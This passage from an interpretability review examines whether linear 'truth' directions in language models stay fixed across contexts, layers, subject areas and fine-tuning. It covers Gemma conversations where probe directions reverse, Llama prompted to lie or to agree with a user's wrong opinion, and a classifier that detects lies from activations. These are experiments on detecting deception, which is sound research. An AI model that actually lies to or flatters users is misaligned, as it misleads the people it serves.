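| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Conversation length can't explain the reversal, because it would also affect the general questions. The consciousness result depends on a debatable label, because the researchers count the model's denials of having experiences as factual. They included the chakras script partly because its correct answers are less ambiguous.

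The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a script where two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the model wrote a story at the user's request, the margin changed much less. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may be because the smaller model processes long contexts less well.

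At the end of each conversation, the same direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but true and false answers about the topic had swapped places along it. One concept that would fit all of these results is "true according to the current speaker". On opposite day, the speaker knows the right answer and gives the wrong one, while the speaker in the chakras script is supposed to believe what it claims. A direction for this concept could stay fixed and still be useless for detecting falsehoods. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, "France Paris" is true whoever writes it, and a sequence has only four tokens. The conversations therefore break two assumptions, that concepts are fixed and that contexts are short.

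Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Lampinen and colleagues estimated a second direction just before the answer, which predicted whether "Yes" was right. Adding it made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. It also did so after the consciousness script, but after the chakras script it made "No" more likely. Someone who had tested only the consciousness script would have wrongly concluded that the vector was reliable in long conversations. Two scripts are too few to show how common such reversals are, and the researchers report no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

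### Honest and lying directions across layers

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar reversal within a single forward pass. They asked a model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether statements were true or false, and instructed it either to be honest or to lie. At each layer, they computed the difference in means between true and false statements under each instruction, then took the cosine between the two directions.

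In the early layers where true and false statements first separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9, the cosine between them fell through zero and ended close to −1. The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion or describe an object's position from another person's point of view.

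The researchers describe this as a rotation, but two directions that never rotate could produce the same cosines. Suppose the activation contains one part for whether the statement is true and another for the answer the model is about to give:

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t+\tau q\,y .$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $q$ is 1 for honest and −1 for lying prompts. The honest offset is $2(t+y)$ and the lying offset is $2(t-y)$. The equation has the same form as the one for negation, so if $t$ and $y$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the offsets is again $(1-r)/(1+r)$, where $r$ is now $\lVert y\rVert^2/\lVert t\rVert^2$.

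| Strength of the answer part, $r$ | Cosine between honest and lying directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.8 |
| 99 | −0.98 |

The cosine falls as the answer part grows through the layers, even though neither $t$ nor $y$ changes direction. With negation, the cosine rose through the layers.

Some reversal by the last layer is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instruction, so the model answered "True" to a true statement in one condition and "False" in the other. The log-ratio formula then implies that the two offsets have inner products of opposite sign with $u(\text{True})-u(\text{False})$. Only the size of the reversal and the layer where it begins are informative.

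To test whether the truth part survives, one could train a single probe at each late layer on honest and lying prompts together, then check whether it still separates true from false statements. The improved probe for Gemma suggests that this can work, since it was trained on a similar mix of ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

The researchers also tested what causes the reversal. They averaged the outputs of individual attention heads over lying prompts and inserted these averages into honest runs. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the answer, and the two truth directions moved apart as the answer changed. The same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude only that the lie and the rotation have a common cause.

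Their negative control is harder to interpret. It used questions that the model got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts without being told to lie. True and false statements separated less clearly for these questions and formed curved patterns in later layers, so a cosine between two directions meant little. These consistently wrong answers should also have produced a reversed direction if the late layers mainly encoded the answer, so the two-part equation doesn't explain everything.

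The toy models have one task, so the relation between a concept and the right output never changes. In a pretrained model, an instruction to lie changes that relation without changing the facts.

### One relation in five subject areas

A relation such as "is part of" connects Osaka with Japan and Lyon with France, so no single offset can represent it. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used a linear map instead. For each subject area and each level of the hierarchy, they approximated the model's own computation from a child's activation $s$ to its parent's:

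$$R(s)=Ws+b .$$

Running the map approximately backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that places in Japan should share. The test of whether the model uses such directions was to subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany on prompts such as "Paris is part of". The edit counted as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

They used only relations that the model already knew, and tested the maps on different branches from the ones they learned them on. For locations, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, it also gives results for edits based on the average activation of each parent's children.

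| Subject area | Right parent identified | Edit succeeded | Edit succeeded using averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 18% |

The researchers then applied maps learned in one area to another. Many still identified the right parents fairly well, but edits succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of areas. A direction that still works for reading a concept in a new area can therefore fail for steering the model. The maps worked best when restricted to 150–250 dimensions, and these subspaces overlapped less between areas than within them.

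Sakata and colleagues also report that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every area. They compared sets of points by their clusters and loops, which doesn't require matching individual points. Two hierarchies were typically 0.3–2.5 apart, while a hierarchy and nouns sampled from ordinary text were about 4.3 apart. However, the hierarchy vectors had been passed through the learned maps, averaged and rescaled to length 1, while the nouns were raw activations. The processing alone could make the hierarchies look alike, so shuffled hierarchies processed the same way would be a better control.

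These results contradict the idea that a relation has the same form throughout the vocabulary. In the co-occurrence model of Korchinski and colleagues, an attribute adds the same vector to every word that has it, so a steering vector from one group of words should work on any other group.

### After further training

The toy theories also describe training on a single kind of data, while developers usually train language models in several stages. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions of similar length to compare Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further on maths problems by reinforcement learning. In both versions, a newly trained probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. But the difference-in-means direction had changed. The cosine between the two versions' directions averaged 0.45 across the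 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17.

This is weak evidence that the old direction had stopped working. Unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the new direction kept much of the old one. Nabi doesn't report how well the old direction separated the groups in the new model, and it may still have separated them well. If the groups are ten times as far apart as their spread, the earlier formula for probe errors gives an error rate of about 1% at a cosine of 0.45 and 20% at 0.17.

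The study also made no comparison with unrelated concepts. In the last layer, the two versions' activations for the same text had an average cosine of only 0.49, so the whole space may have changed. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. The study compared only two versions of one small model, but its method would be easy to repeat with better controls.

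### Maps that appear within a prompt

In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and prompted language models with a random walk over it, a sequence in which each word neighbours the one before. As the walk grew longer, the arrangement of the words' activations came to resemble the grid. Fixed word vectors can't produce this change, because the grid's layout exists only in the prompt.

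Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. One of their measures adds up the squared distances between all pairs of words and takes the share that comes from neighbours in the grid or line. If four words in a line lie in the right order at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the share is 3/20, or 0.15. If the middle two swap places, it rises to 0.45. The share generally fell as the walks got longer.

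They then tested whether the models could use the layout. When the walk was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid neighbour. They often failed when the same walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The layout was equally clear in the activations in both cases.

In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "move two rows down", and had to apply it to another word. They got about 40% right on the small grid. For one-step rules, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would give 33%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so learning the rule wasn't the main problem. The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

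One possible reason is that the grid in the activations comes from information about preceding words rather than from a map. In a walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, and the activation at "apple" probably contains some information about that word. Suppose the words lie on a line and start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each word's average activation is its own vector plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Neighbours then have a cosine of 0.44, words two steps apart 0.06, and more distant words 0. This produces the layout without the network computing any positions. The layout would also fade in the examples of the rule, where different words come before "apple".

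*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better performance in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. In one experiment, each position on the grid had four words, deliberately chosen to be close in meaning, and the walk left out the steps between certain words. The model still scored these unseen steps higher than invalid ones, so it wasn't just copying pairs it had seen. However, it may have generalised from words with similar meanings instead of locating positions on a grid.

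Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight a path the activations follow from one token to the next. Longer walks made the path straighter, and across five context lengths its straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid next words. But the path at the answer didn't become straighter in tasks such as naming a country's capital from a few examples, and it became less straight with riddles. Straighter paths therefore don't generally indicate that a model has learned a task from its context. The researchers also didn't alter the path to test whether it affects predictions.

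The activations of commercial models are usually available only to their developers, so Lepori and colleagues could test only the answers of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller reasoning models. These did better than the open models on lines but failed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. They could usually recognise that a walk came from a grid, so they seem to have trouble working out its exact layout or using it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

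Yang and colleagues cite a first-hand study of commercial models by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) as evidence of approximately linear directions for emotions. A direction found in one setting may not keep its meaning in others.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

One kind of toy model does include changing contexts. A hidden process generates the text, and a good predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are its *belief*. Suppose a machine prints x with probability 80% in state A and 20% in state B, and otherwise prints y. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 10%. If both states are equally likely at first, the belief in A changes as follows.

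| Text so far | Probability that the machine is now in state A |
|---|---|
| (none) | 50% |
| x | 74% |
| x x | 84% |
| x y | 43% |

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from processes of this kind. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that occur can form a fractal. A linear map from the activations reproduced the fractal. In this toy model, the directions stay fixed and the context moves the activation along them. This resembles what happened in Gemma, if the hidden state includes which kind of speaker is producing the text.

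Beliefs can also lie on a curve. Suppose a model has to estimate an unknown number, and each possible belief is a narrow, bell-shaped probability distribution. The midpoint of a straight line between a belief centred on 20 and one centred on 40 is a belief with two peaks, one at each number. The curve of bell-shaped beliefs instead passes through one centred on 30. Steering in a straight line can therefore produce a belief that no ordinary text would give the model, even when activations depend linearly on the probabilities.

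Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found curved belief representations in a pretrained model. Steering activations in a straight line had different effects from steering them along the curve. As in toy models, context moves activations through an organised set of beliefs. The mechanism is harder to test in pretrained models because nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text.

### Failure, or local directions

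Under the strictest version of the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has one direction that works in every context and subject area. These observations are hard to reconcile with that version. The hypothesis could be wrong, or it could hold only locally, with directions that depend on the context.

If the hypothesis is wrong, a linear probe retrained in a new setting should often fail on new examples from that setting. If the hypothesis holds locally, the retrained probe should work, and its direction should change with something identifiable, such as the instruction or the subject area. Most of the evidence fits the local version better. True and false statements were linearly separable under both honest and lying instructions, and maps for hierarchies worked on unseen branches of the same subject area. The consistently wrong answers in Llama and the curved beliefs fit the local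 version less well.

Local directions may also be unnecessary in some cases. The Gemma results are compatible with one fixed direction for what the current speaker takes to be true, and the Llama results are compatible with fixed directions for truth and for the answer. Researchers would then have mislabeled the direction, as with black and white pieces in Othello.

The local version is also too easy to satisfy. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, and with thousands of dimensions a probe can fit almost any small set of labels. A testable local hypothesis must predict a direction in a new context before anyone measures it there. Yang and colleagues came closest to such a test with a classifier that used an activation's path through the layers to tell apart three kinds of behaviour, such as honest answers and successful lies. They trained it on explicit instructions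 to lie and tested it on role-play, for example with a salesperson who profits from exaggerating. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 33% for chance and 82% for a classifier trained on the role-play itself. Some of the structure carried over to role-play, but the classifier predicted behaviour rather than the direction itself.
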